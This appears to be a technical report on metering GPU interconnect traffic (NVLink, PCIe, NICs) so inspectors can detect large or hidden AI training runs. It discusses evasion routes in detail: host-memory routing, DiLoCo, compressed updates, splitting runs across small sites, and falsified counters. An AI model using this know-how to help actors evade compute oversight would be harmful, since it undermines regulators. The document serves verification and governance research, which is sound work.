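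Taking more local steps makes the copies drift further apart, and averaging them then gives a worse model, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains. Too much compression can also harm the model. Douillard and colleagues could shrink each value to four bits with almost no loss of quality, but two bits raised the model's error by 32%. Lidin and colleagues could use two bits because they kept track of what they had left out.

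The methods are still improving. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the time between exchanges during training, and reached a slightly lower error than DiLoCo with 73 exchanges instead of 100. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) no longer requires all the groups to synchronise fully at once, which could help an operator whose host route is slow on only some servers. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) simulated training a 70-billion-parameter model with one group at a fifth of the normal bandwidth. The slow group held back both DiLoCo and ordinary data parallelism, and exchanging updates with only one or two other groups reduced the problem.

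### Rahman's simulation

Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether these methods would let a developer hide a large run from regulators. In the simulation, the developer splits its hardware among sites that each have at most the computing power of 16 H100s. The sites are connected at 100 Mb/s, 2,000 times slower than the 200 Gb/s card in the example above.

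The simulation multiplies the total computation by several efficiency factors. Training for many steps between exchanges wastes 2–10% of the computation in the simulated runs, and compressing updates 150-fold wastes about 1%. Averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different data causes the largest loss, up to 85% in some runs. Splitting the model itself between sites causes a further loss.

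Rahman found that a run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would need 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware. Efficiency would be 37%, so the developer would need nearly three times as much hardware as with a single cluster. The model would also be smaller than ideal, because each site has to hold a full copy. Its quality would match that of a well-proportioned model trained with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

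The same target costs far more on very slow connections.

| Bandwidth at each site | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 16 | $13 million |
| 300 Mb/s | 23 | $19 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

The larger results are uncertain because Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. The simulation also assumes the developer has up to two years and ample training data. But its bandwidths are so far below those of any host route in the 70-billion-parameter example that training through the host would still be feasible even if the simulation had a large error.

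### How large a slowdown would deter an operator?

Scher and Thiergart set their target as high as a 100-fold slowdown because they expect governments to try to evade the bandwidth limit, and they doubt that doubling the training time would stop one. The host routes in the 70-billion-parameter example fall far short of that target. They make training up to three times slower if the operator keeps the same training method, and slow it less if the operator uses pipeline parallelism, larger batches or DiLoCo.

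In the example, ordinary data-parallel training would run 100 times slower if the available bandwidth fell to about 0.65 GB/s per server. If the operator exchanged updates only every 30 steps, the same slowdown would require a fall to 22 MB/s, or to about 5 MB/s if the updates also used four-bit values. Even the management port provides about 100 MB/s, well above both of those figures. Using only that port would make ordinary data-parallel training about 645 times slower, but the slowdown would be 22-fold with updates every 30 steps and about sixfold with four-bit values as well, leaving aside any loss of quality.

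Very low bandwidth has a similar effect on smaller models. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) gives the example of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 200 Mb/s connections, where a step takes 0.1 seconds to compute and 168 seconds to exchange the gradients. Exchanging gradients at every step would make such a run impractical, but the average delay per step falls in proportion to the frequency of exchanges.

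Whether a threefold slowdown deters anyone depends on the operator. A company racing its competitors might find it unacceptable, since a 30-day run would take 90 days or need roughly three times as many GPUs. A government that wanted a prohibited model might accept the delay or the extra GPUs. The slowdown could still help inspectors. Rahman points out that a longer operation gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to expose it, and a larger one needs more equipment and staff.

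## Must PCIe and host-side links be counted as well?

PCIe and host-side links must be counted if the meter is on the accelerators, because counting NVLink alone misses every route through the host and the ordinary GPUDirect RDMA traffic between servers. An inspector can safely leave PCIe out only if they meter every network link that leaves each server, including the storage and management links. That would be enough to detect a run spread over many servers, provided the inspector knows about every link.

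### Four counting rules compared

The table applies four possible rules to an eight-GPU B300 server. The bandwidth column shows how much traffic the meters would have to handle in each direction, a rough guide to how hard they would be to build.

| What the meter counts | Host routes that escape | Bandwidth to cover | What the count reveals about scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink only | all of them | 7,200 GB/s | how much the GPUs in one server exchange |
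| NVLink and GPU-paired NICs | those using storage or management cards, and those inside a server | 8,000 GB/s | how much servers exchange over the usual route |
| Every link at the accelerator edge, except to the chip's own memory | none | 7,700 GB/s | how much each GPU exchanges, but not where the data goes |
| Every link leaving the server | those inside a server | 900 GB/s | how much servers exchange over any route |

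An NVLink-only count is weak evidence of training even when the operator is honest, because inference also keeps NVLink busy. On this server, the count also does not show whether the eight GPUs are working alone or with thousands of others.

Adding the paired NICs fixes that for a normal training run and also catches host-staged traffic that leaves through those cards. But if communication fully overlapped with the backward pass, two unmetered 400 Gb/s storage cards per server would be enough to train the 70-billion-parameter example with no slowdown. This rule therefore works poorly against an operator who is trying to evade it.

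Metering every link that leaves the server requires only three more network meters, two for the DPUs and one for the management port, and no meters on NVLink. The total metered bandwidth is about an eighth of what the other rules require. A gradient sent to another server has to cross one of these links, whether or not it has passed through host memory. The meters would miss two GPUs exchanging data through a host buffer in the same server, but the server's eight GPUs are too few for a large training run.

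However, one server may be too small a unit for judging scale. A large model can need several servers to answer users' questions, and its inference traffic would then cross the metered links too. An inspector could instead add up the traffic entering and leaving a group of about a hundred chips, like the groups in Scher and Thiergart's bandwidth limit, and ignore traffic between servers inside the group.

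### Why the edge rule closes the host route

On every host route, the gradient first leaves the GPU's package over PCIe or, on a superchip, NVLink-C2C. A meter that covers those links counts the data whether the CPU then forwards it, adds it up or sends it through a storage card, so the inspector doesn't need a list of possible routes. For a superchip, this holds only if the metered boundary leaves the CPU outside.

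Another advantage of metering at the chip's edge is that an operator can't easily add a link to a finished chip, while servers are easier to change. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray in NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, has eight slots for PCIe drives, and that some may be empty. An inspector relying on the server boundary would have to check that nobody had used one of these slots to add an unmetered connection.

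The rule leaves out the chip's own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in the same package as the processor. An H100 moves about 3 TB/s to and from this memory, more than three times its NVLink bandwidth, and those bytes are not exchanges with other chips. But the exception should cover only memory that no other chip can use. If it covered all memory, two accelerators could exchange gradients through a shared memory device without adding to the count.

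An edge count's main weakness is that it doesn't show where the data went. A GPU in a group of eight and a GPU in a group of 8,000 can send similar amounts of data. Petrie and Aarne's interlock could supply the missing information. The operator would declare which accelerators may communicate, and the interlocks would encrypt the data so that only those accelerators could read it. The CPU could still forward encrypted gradients, but it couldn't add them up unless the scheme also gave it a key. Petrie and Aarne describe the same problem for network switches that do calculations on the data passing through them.

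An interlock built into the chip would take years to introduce. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in equipment of this kind would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a similar estimate for on-chip metering, of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment.

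Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing or reprogramming the NIC as a faster alternative. This is practical, since Amazon already puts its own NICs in NVL72 systems. But traffic between GPUs over NVLink, or between a GPU and host memory, does not pass through a NIC. On a B300 server, replacing only the paired NICs would leave the storage cards unmetered. Replacing all of them would let the inspector meter traffic at the server boundary, but not at the accelerator edge.

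### Counting each byte once

Adding up every available counter would overstate the traffic. A byte that travels between servers by GPUDirect RDMA crosses two PCIe links and two NICs, so four counters record it.

Suppose the GPUs in two servers make four transfers. All figures are in GB.

| Transfer | Sent by GPUs | Received by GPUs | Sent by NICs | Received by NICs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 GB over NVLink within a server | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
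| 30 GB by GPUDirect RDMA between servers | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 GB through host memory between servers | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 GB through host memory within a server | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **120** | **120** | **50** | **50** |

The GPUs sent 120 GB, but the four totals add up to 340 GB. Dividing by a fixed number wouldn't correct this, because the counters record traffic between servers four times and traffic within a server only twice. An operator could change the total just by moving work so that more or less of the traffic stays within a server.

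The inspector can avoid this problem by adding up only the bytes that each accelerator sends out over all its links, which gives 120 GB here. The NIC figures separately measure how much data left the servers. For that total, the inspector should again count only the bytes sent, which come to 50 GB.

The inspector should still record the bytes the GPUs receive, without adding them to the bytes they send. The two totals match in this example, but they often won't in practice. Training data arriving from storage adds only to the bytes received, and a saved copy of the model adds only to the bytes sent. Schultheis and Alistarh's software lets GPUs read the same weights from host memory many times, so the bytes sent would seriously understate how much the GPUs were sharing.

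### When the CPU adds the gradients

Even a count that includes every byte exactly once can be misleading, because the same training can produce different amounts of traffic. For example, DeepSeek's HFReduce, which does the adding on CPUs, roughly halves the bytes each GPU sends compared with a ring all-reduce.

For a 256 MB gradient on eight GPUs, the data each GPU sends falls from 448 MB to 256 MB. On the 1,440 GPUs of DeepSeek's largest test, it would fall from almost 512 MB to 256 MB. An and colleagues use a slightly different formula for the ring, (2*n* − 1)/*n* times the gradient for *n* GPUs, but this also approaches twice the gradient as *n* grows. An inspector who had calibrated a PCIe meter on ring traffic would estimate about half as many updates as the operator had actually made.

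How far the count falls depends on where the meter is. The next table shows this for the 70-billion-parameter example, in which 128 servers use tensor parallelism over NVLink and exchange gradients with one another at every step.

| Bytes sent per training step | GPUs add the gradients | CPUs add the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Each GPU, over PCIe | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Each GPU, over all links | 335 GB | 318 GB |
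| Each server, over its NICs | 278 GB | 278 GB |

The PCIe count halves, but the total at the accelerator edge falls by only 5%, because about 300 GB of that total comes from tensor parallelism. The count at the server boundary stays the same because the servers still have to combine their gradients over the network. With either a ring or HFReduce's trees, each server sends nearly twice the gradient's size on average. The server-boundary count is therefore a steadier measure of data-parallel training, but an inspector would also benefit from the edge count, which shows whether traffic is leaving the GPUs by an unexpected route.

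Network switches can produce the same halving as the host route. With NVIDIA's SHARP technology, they can add gradients together in transit, so each sender needs to send its gradient only once. A meter's designer would have to allow for a factor of two even if nobody used host memory.

The count also depends on the type of parallelism and the network layout. Avesani and colleagues note that technical reports on leading models often omit both. An inspector therefore couldn't calibrate a meter from published descriptions, and would need the operator to declare its methods or run a test on the same machines.

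An error of a factor of two, like the smaller error from FlexLink, matters mainly if a rule sets a precise limit on bytes. Exchanging updates every 30 steps, as in Lidin and colleagues' run, changes the count far more than CPU summing does.

### The US export rule of 2022

The United States has already written a rule that covers all of a chip's links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a control called 3A090, which required a licence to export certain advanced chips to China. A chip fell under the control if it met two conditions:

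- It could transfer at least 600 GB/s, adding both directions and all its inputs and outputs, to or from chips "other than volatile memories".
- Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800.

The transfer test is similar to the edge rule. It included PCIe as well as NVLink and left out the chip's own memory. It also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so a chip would still have been covered if its links were limited only by software that a customer could change. Exporters had to use the highest rate the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

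NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower NVLink. The table adds up each chip's bandwidth in both directions.

| Chip | NVLink | PCIe | Total | Reaches 600 GB/s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 664 GB/s | yes |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 464 GB/s | no |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 1,028 GB/s | yes |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 528 GB/s | no |

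Counting PCIe made the limit somewhat stricter. If the rule had covered only NVLink, NVIDIA could have given the H800 almost 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. Because the rule also counted PCIe, the maximum was just under 472 GB/s.

That control wasn't strict enough to prevent large-scale training. It applied only to chips that met both a link-speed condition and a computing-performance condition, so it didn't cover the H800, which had slower links. The H800 kept the H100's speed for AI calculations, about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That speed gives a score of roughly 15,800, more than three times the performance threshold. DeepSeek coped with the H800's slower NVLink by avoiding tensor parallelism.

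In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the transfer test. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), attributes the change to public comments, recent technology and a review of the first rule's effect on national security. The bureau's revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explains that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. One of the bureau's replies to public comments in that document says the transfer test remains, but the new criteria don't include it, and the press release confirms its removal.

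Under the revised rule, a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a data-centre chip under the control. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 also qualified if its "performance density" was 5.92 or more. The bureau added the density test to stop buyers from combining larger numbers of smaller chips to get the same computing power.

The 2022 rule had no PCIe loophole and still failed, because developers could train well with slower links. Other limits on bandwidth could fail the same way. A meter is less vulnerable because it counts the data that links actually carry, whereas the rule was based on how fast a chip's links could run. A large training run on H800s would still produce a high count. But the H800 also shows how quickly a company can design around a published threshold, and training software is easier to change than a chip.

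### What current chips can already count

NVIDIA's GPUs already have some of the necessary counters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing a RAND analysis, reports that the H100 can measure its NVLink and PCIe bandwidth, as well as its calculations, memory accesses and power use. Regulators could adapt these counters, and new logic on the chip could enforce limits set by a licence.

PCIe counters are especially common. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine readings available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation (2016). They include PCIe traffic in each direction but not NVLink traffic. Software can take these readings once a second without measurably slowing the GPU, and it needs no access to the operator's code, model weights or training data.

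More detailed measurements can slow a job greatly. The same paper notes that WAVE, another monitoring system, relies on NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a tool for finding faults in GPU programs that adds 1,200% to 5,300% to their running time. A job that normally takes an hour would take between 13 and 54 hours. The ordinary PCIe reading is much more practical for counting bytes.

If that reading gives the transfer rate at one moment rather than a running total, an inspector who checks it once a second could miss short bursts, which are common in gradient traffic. The reading also leaves out NVLink-C2C, so an inspector of GB300 machines would need a separate counter for host-staged traffic.

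Trust is a bigger problem, because the counters are on chips that the operator controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the record of hardware security features mixed at best, and notes that fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The built-in counters are a cheap way to start metering PCIe, but they can't settle a dispute with an operator who may have tampered with them.

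### The case against counting PCIe

Cost is a weak reason to leave PCIe out of an edge meter, though it is a good reason to hesitate over building one at all. On a B300, PCIe adds only 64 GB/s to the 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth that the meter would have to cover anyway, an increase of 7%. PCIe also adds little to the work of encryption, which is far more demanding than counting. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting its PCIe traffic about 0.5%. (Their printed PCIe calculation uses the wrong bandwidth, but the result is right for 128 GB/s.) As a rough guide, they would accept a 1–2% increase in costs in typical cases and 5% where regulations required it.

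Privacy is a more serious objection. PCIe can carry users' questions, training data, program code and model weights, so a device that can read the traffic could be used to steal valuable information. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that taps on a cluster's internal network could capture the tensors used in its computations as an extra check on the operator, who might reasonably regard this as a security risk. A byte counter only needs to record the amount of data, and an inspector could verify that the device cannot store or transmit anything else.

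Even byte counts can reveal details of a training run if the inspector gets them often enough. Readings taken every second might show how long each training step takes or when a run stops and restarts. A daily total would reveal much less, but it would also be less useful for telling one kind of work from another.

The last objection is that PCIe counts are noisy, because loading data, saving the model and moving optimizer state all add to them without any exchange of gradients. Leaving PCIe out would remove that noise, but it would also let training traffic pass uncounted through host memory.

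Counts taken at the server boundary are also noisy. Cankaya and colleagues note that chatbots often stream their answers in very small messages, sometimes one token each, which uses much more data than the text itself. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 85 KB/s for 128 accelerators corresponds to about 40,000 tokens per second. If each token travelled in its own 200-byte message, the traffic would be about 8 MB/s. That is still about 16,000 times less than ordinary training traffic, but it is close to the 13 MB/s that they suggest for training with infrequent, heavily compressed updates.

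An inspector can handle noise more easily by keeping a separate total for each link type and direction. A large checkpoint would then raise the count of bytes sent over PCIe and leave the NVLink count unchanged. If the operator moved gradients from NVLink to host memory, the PCIe count would rise in both directions while the NVLink count fell. A single combined total could hide that shift.

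## Can a PCIe count tell training from ordinary host traffic?

The volume of PCIe traffic alone can't separate training from inference. Answering questions about long documents can move as much data over PCIe as a large training run, and a server doing permitted fine-tuning on its own can produce the same count as a server in a 1,024-GPU run. An inspector can learn more from when the data moves, in which direction, and whether it then leaves the server, but some permitted work would look like training on each of those measures too.

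### What ordinary work sends over PCIe

The following budget uses the earlier example of one eight-GPU server training a model with 70 billion parameters, where each step takes 4.3 seconds.

Training text is by far the smallest item. The server processes about 32,768 tokens per step, or about 130 KB at four bytes each. Scher and Thiergart calculate a similarly small 278 KB of text per step for a group of 128 GPUs training Llama 3.1 405B.

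Loading the model moves 140 GB, at the start of a job and whenever the server switches to another model. A checkpoint, from which training can resume after a failure, is larger. It stores the weights at two bytes per parameter and commonly another 12 bytes per parameter for a more precise copy of the weights and the optimizer's two running averages. The total is 980 GB, or about 8 GB per server if 128 servers each save an equal part.

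The 12-byte portion takes up 840 GB, more than the combined memory of eight 80 GB GPUs. A developer fine-tuning the model on a server with eight such GPUs might therefore keep that portion in host memory and let the CPU update the weights. At every step, the GPUs would send 140 GB of gradients to the host and receive 140 GB of new weights.

Inference can also move a lot of data over PCIe. As a model reads text, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Zhao and colleagues report that this attention cache, or KV cache, takes 0.33 MB per token for Qwen-2.5 72B, which uses grouped attention to save space, so a 100,000-token document needs 33 GB. Operators often move caches to host memory to make room on the GPUs, then bring them back when the user asks another question.

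| Traffic over the GPUs' PCIe links | Out of the GPUs | Into the GPUs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | – | 130 KB | every step |
| Model loading | – | 140 GB | start of a job |
| Checkpoint, shared among 128 servers | 8 GB | – | occasionally |
| Optimizer state in host memory | 140 GB | 140 GB | every step |
| Attention cache for 100,000 tokens | 33 GB | 33 GB | when stored, and at each reuse |
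| Gradients in a ring of 128 servers | 278 GB | 278 GB | every step |
| Gradients added by the CPUs | 140 GB | 140 GB | every step |

The last two rows are for the large training run. The final row has the same figures as fine-tuning on one server with optimizer state in host memory, so a PCIe count can't distinguish the two, even though the large run uses 128 times as many GPUs.

Real counters would read slightly higher than the values in the table. The PCIe counters on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer, include protocol headers as well as data, according to *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025).

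### When inference moves as much as training

*Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives the example of asking Llama 3.1 405B a 32-token question about a 65,000-token document. The GPUs need about 13 milliseconds to process the question, but the document's 33 GB cache takes about 500 milliseconds to reach them at PCIe's rated speed, and would take over two seconds at the 15 GB/s measured in practice. Ordinary conversations have the same imbalance on a smaller scale. In a collection of 90,000 ChatGPT conversations, half of the user messages had fewer than 20 tokens, while half of the accumulated histories had more than 3,200.

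The large training run in the table sends and receives 278 GB in each direction every 4.3 seconds, or about 65 GB/s each way. An inference server that loads two 33 GB caches per second receives 66 GB/s. If each of its eight GPUs received data at the measured 15 GB/s, the total would be 120 GB/s.

Training can also move much less data than inference. If the servers exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, the average would fall to about 2 GB/s. A threshold low enough to catch that run would also flag a server that loaded one long document every 15 seconds.

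The inspector would also need to know which model and software the server was running. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its attention cache to 70 KB per token, so the 100,000-token document takes 7 GB instead of 33 GB. *InferScale* (2026), a system that gives chatbots a memory of past conversations, can keep 1.8 to 4.8 GB of cached data per conversation in host memory, but sends the GPU only the parts relevant to each request.

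### Regular timing

Training repeats the same cycle thousands of times, whereas user requests arrive at irregular intervals. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used this rhythm in network traffic to diagnose slow training jobs on a commercial platform whose customers don't disclose how their jobs are set up. It groups GPUs that communicate with one another into jobs, then uses gaps in the traffic to find where each training step begins and ends. With one minute of traffic records, it identified every job correctly.

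Jiang and colleagues also distinguished pipeline parallelism, where transfers between two GPUs are all the same size, from data parallelism, where sizes vary. A meter's designer could use this difference to interpret byte counts. But the researchers were separating training jobs from each other on a platform built for training, so they did not have to separate training from inference. Their network records also do not cover traffic inside a server.

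Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular drops in a data centre's power use that occur when GPUs stop computing to exchange gradients. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms for 1% of inference workloads. An operator could disturb this pattern, but the only disturbance that hid training from the detector increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93–267% in small experiments. With a whole day of data, the method still detected at least 87% of those disguised runs.

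The method detects a regular schedule, though, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other workloads with a similar cycle also trigger it. On PCIe, fine-tuning on one server has the same rhythm as large-scale training. An inference job that processes equally long documents in fixed batches could also load its caches at regular intervals.

The meter also has to take readings often enough to distinguish individual training steps. Kimpson and colleagues needed at least two readings per second because they assumed steps of about one second. One reading per second would be enough for the 4.3-second steps in the 70-billion-parameter example, but a reading every 15 seconds would combine three or four steps.

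### Equal flow in both directions

Gradient traffic in a ring is balanced between the two directions, whereas model loading and checkpoints each flow one way. An inspector with separate counts for each direction could therefore exclude some of the largest transfers in the budget.

Attention cache traffic is harder to distinguish from training traffic, because each cache has to leave the GPU before it can come back. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) describes tests in which the GPUs compute a cache, move it to host memory, and later reload it instead of recomputing it. If users return to each document once, 33 GB goes out and 33 GB comes in, which is as balanced as gradient traffic. If they return ten times, ten times as much data comes in as goes out.

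Inference with tensor parallelism also uses all-reduces, so its traffic is balanced at every moment. All of that traffic crosses PCIe on servers without NVLink, but little of it does on servers with NVLink.

Some training traffic is also unbalanced. In Schultheis and Alistarh's software, for example, GPUs reread weights from host memory. So an inspector can't treat unbalanced traffic as proof that no training took place.

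### Whether the data leaves the server

A large run has to combine gradients from many servers, whereas optimizer state and attention caches can stay in one server's host memory. Comparing PCIe counts with NIC counts would therefore separate the large run from the fine-tuning job that looks identical on PCIe. At every step, the large run sends 278 GB out of the server and receives 278 GB back, while the fine-tuning job moves almost nothing over the network.

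An inspector could collect the necessary readings with existing tools. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), a study of wasted electricity, recorded PCIe, NVLink and network traffic every second on a large academic cluster and matched them to the cluster's job records. NVLink readings were unavailable on some GPU types.

The amounts entering and leaving host memory may not match, even in a large run. If the CPUs add the gradients in the 70-billion-parameter example, 140 GB enters each server's host memory and 278 GB leaves the server. If each of the eight GPUs held its own copy of a smaller model, eight gradients would enter host memory, but only about two gradients' worth of data would leave the server. The inspector should therefore look for incoming and outgoing traffic that rises and falls together, rather than for equal totals.

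Some inference also sends large amounts of data out of the server. Operators increasingly use one group of servers to read prompts and another to write the answers, and the first group must send its attention caches to the second. *AI Inference Fabric Benchmarking* (2026), a draft set of tests for inference networks, covers such transfers by RDMA. This traffic flows mainly one way, so the direction test helps tell it from training.

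Expert parallelism passes both tests because its traffic flows both ways between servers. In Zhao and colleagues' best-case estimate for DeepSeek-V3 inference, each GPU's 400 Gb/s NIC constantly carries 50 GB/s. The GPUs in the 70-billion-parameter training example send only about 8 GB/s each. The inspector could use volume to tell this inference from training only by measuring traffic at the boundary of the whole group of servers that runs one copy of the model.

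### Classifiers that combine several readings

Researchers have had more success when they combine PCIe traffic with other measurements. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* trained a classifier on 1,404 runs across nine GPU models, using the nine readings mentioned earlier, which include power, temperature and PCIe traffic. The classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy.

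The classifier first decides whether the work is AI, then whether it is training or inference. For the second decision, it uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings, not their absolute levels. Another of the paper's tests suggests why levels are unreliable, since 101 of 286 non-training configurations did as much calculation per byte of GPU memory traffic as training does.

The 98.2% accuracy came from all nine readings together, so PCIe traffic alone would probably do worse. All the tests ran on single servers with at most eight GPUs, where no gradients crossed a network. The false-alarm rate was about 3%, so at a site with 10,000 GPUs doing permitted work, the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 of them at any moment. The inspector could reduce this by waiting for repeated alarms. Accuracy fell to 43% for the hardest type of disguised training when the classifier had no examples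 of it to learn from.

Power readings could help show whether PCIe traffic comes from training. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* reports that GPUs waiting for caches used only 28% of their rated power on average. Training normally keeps GPUs much busier, though a training run slowed by routing its traffic through the host would also leave them idle part of the time.

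Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured power more directly, with a probe around a GPU's power cables. Five seconds of current readings were enough to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer's weight update, a step that inference doesn't have. Fine-tuning on one server also includes this step, so the probe can show that a GPU is training but not how many others are training with it. The NIC counts could help determine that number.

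These classifiers learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work and flagged anything that departed from it. On one GPU running a small model, this caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The monitor can fail if its recording is incomplete or includes training. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. Including some training was more serious, because the monitor could then miss hidden training without any false alarms to reveal the problem. A PCIe version would need an especially thorough recording, because traffic depends on the length of users' documents and how often users return to them.

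All the classifiers that rely on the GPU's own readings assume those readings haven't been falsified. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues explore an alternative in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). An inspector sends the GPU test problems and times the answers. Slow answers suggest the GPU is busy with other work, but they don't show what that work is.

### A prototype on two servers

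Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a working monitor based on Scher and Thiergart's idea. They rented two servers, each with two A100 GPUs on PCIe cards, and connected them by 100 Gb/s Ethernet. The servers had neither NVLink nor GPUDirect RDMA, so all training traffic between them passed through host memory. In this small test, a NIC meter was able to detect host-staged training.

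A program on each server recorded the bytes and packets crossing the NIC, along with PCIe traffic inside the server. It saved a reading every 15 seconds, and the graphs show five-minute averages. These are the main results for traffic between the servers:

| Workload | Traffic |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2–3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training, exchanging updates every 500 steps | close to zero, with bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
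| Image generation, one request every two seconds | peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Text generation with Llama 2 70B | about 10 KB/s |

The two training runs used Llama 3.1 8B and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion parameters. Both runs split the model's weights across all four GPUs, so the servers exchanged weights as well as gradients at every step. Video generation produced less traffic than image generation because each video took longer to compute.

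Sarbakysh and Moskvin set two alarm thresholds, 1 MB/s and 2 GB per hour. Ordinary training traffic was at least 2,000 times the first threshold. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts were still 150 to 200 times the 1 MB/s threshold. It would also exceed the 2 GB hourly threshold, since one exchange for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test compressed updates like those of Lidin and colleagues.

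The hourly total includes short bursts that the rate alarm, which samples every 15 seconds, can miss between readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the total the more reliable signal. A hard limit of 1 MB/s would not depend on sampling.

The thresholds leave little room for image generation. A server that sent images at 700 KB/s for an hour would send 2.5 GB and exceed the hourly allowance, and doubling the number of requests would probably exceed the rate threshold too. Larger inference groups would also have trouble staying within them, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 need about 1.4 MB/s for text alone. They chose the thresholds mainly by looking at the graphs, and present them as suitable only for their own models and cluster.

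Loading a model is another exception. A 70-billion-parameter model would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s and use up 70 hours of the volume allowance. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or loading models from a server that the inspector has checked.

The paper acknowledges other limits of the prototype. It was tested on only four GPUs with small models, far below the scale of a production cluster, and the tests left out stored attention caches, research experiments and non-AI work. They also left out reinforcement learning, which combines a lot of inference with a little training, and methods that train only a small set of added parameters. Both could reduce the difference in traffic that the monitor relies on. The monitor covered the main Ethernet card but not every NIC or the management network, and it ran on the operator's own machines, where the operator could easily falsify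 its reports.

### Why those thresholds would not work on PCIe

The thresholds suit links between servers because, as long as each server runs its own copy of the model, inference sends little across those links except users' requests and the finished answers. Inside a server, PCIe also carries caches, weights and intermediate results. The cache takes up 0.33 MB per token, so a limit of 1 MB/s would let the server move the cache for only three tokens per second. The cache for one 100,000-token document would take nine hours to load and use up more than 16 hours of the volume allowance.

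The prototype's text-generation test would probably have exceeded the limit on PCIe as well. Llama 2 70B is too large for one 80 GB GPU, so the two GPUs in a server had to share it. If they used tensor parallelism, the usual method, each generated token would need 160 all-reduces of 16 KB, and each GPU would send about 2.6 MB per token over PCIe. Even one token per second would exceed 1 MB/s, while the NIC would carry only a few bytes of text.

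Raising the PCIe threshold would not solve the problem. A server that loads two long documents per second uses 66 GB/s, so a threshold high enough to allow it would also allow the 65 GB/s of ordinary gradient traffic in the 70-billion-parameter example.

On a B300 server, where all gradients bound for other servers cross the GPUs' PCIe links, a low PCIe count is more informative than a high one. A full gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model is 140 GB, so if all eight GPUs together sent only 2 GB over PCIe in an hour, they could not have sent even one, though they could have sent a heavily compressed update. A high count doesn't show whether the data left the server, so the inspector would have to check the NICs.

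## What would make the counts complete and trustworthy?

An inspector who relies on byte counts needs to know that the meters cover every link and that the readings are true. Accurate counters on the eight GPU-paired NICs miss any traffic through a ninth card, and even with a counter on every link, the inspector can't trust the readings if the operator can change them.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ask the operator to vouch for both coverage and accuracy, but monitoring software on the operator's own servers can't establish either. The software gets its list of network cards from the operating system, which the operator controls, so the operator could hide a card or alter a reading.

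They suggest attestation as a stronger alternative, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement identifying itself and the software it is running. CPUs, GPUs and network chips can already do this, according to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. Attestation helps with accuracy, because an inspector can check that a genuine chip is running the approved monitor, but not with coverage, because an undeclared card never has to attest. It can also fail under physical attack. Petrie and Aarne describe how a precisely timed disturbance to a chip's power supply can make the chip accept unauthorised firmware.

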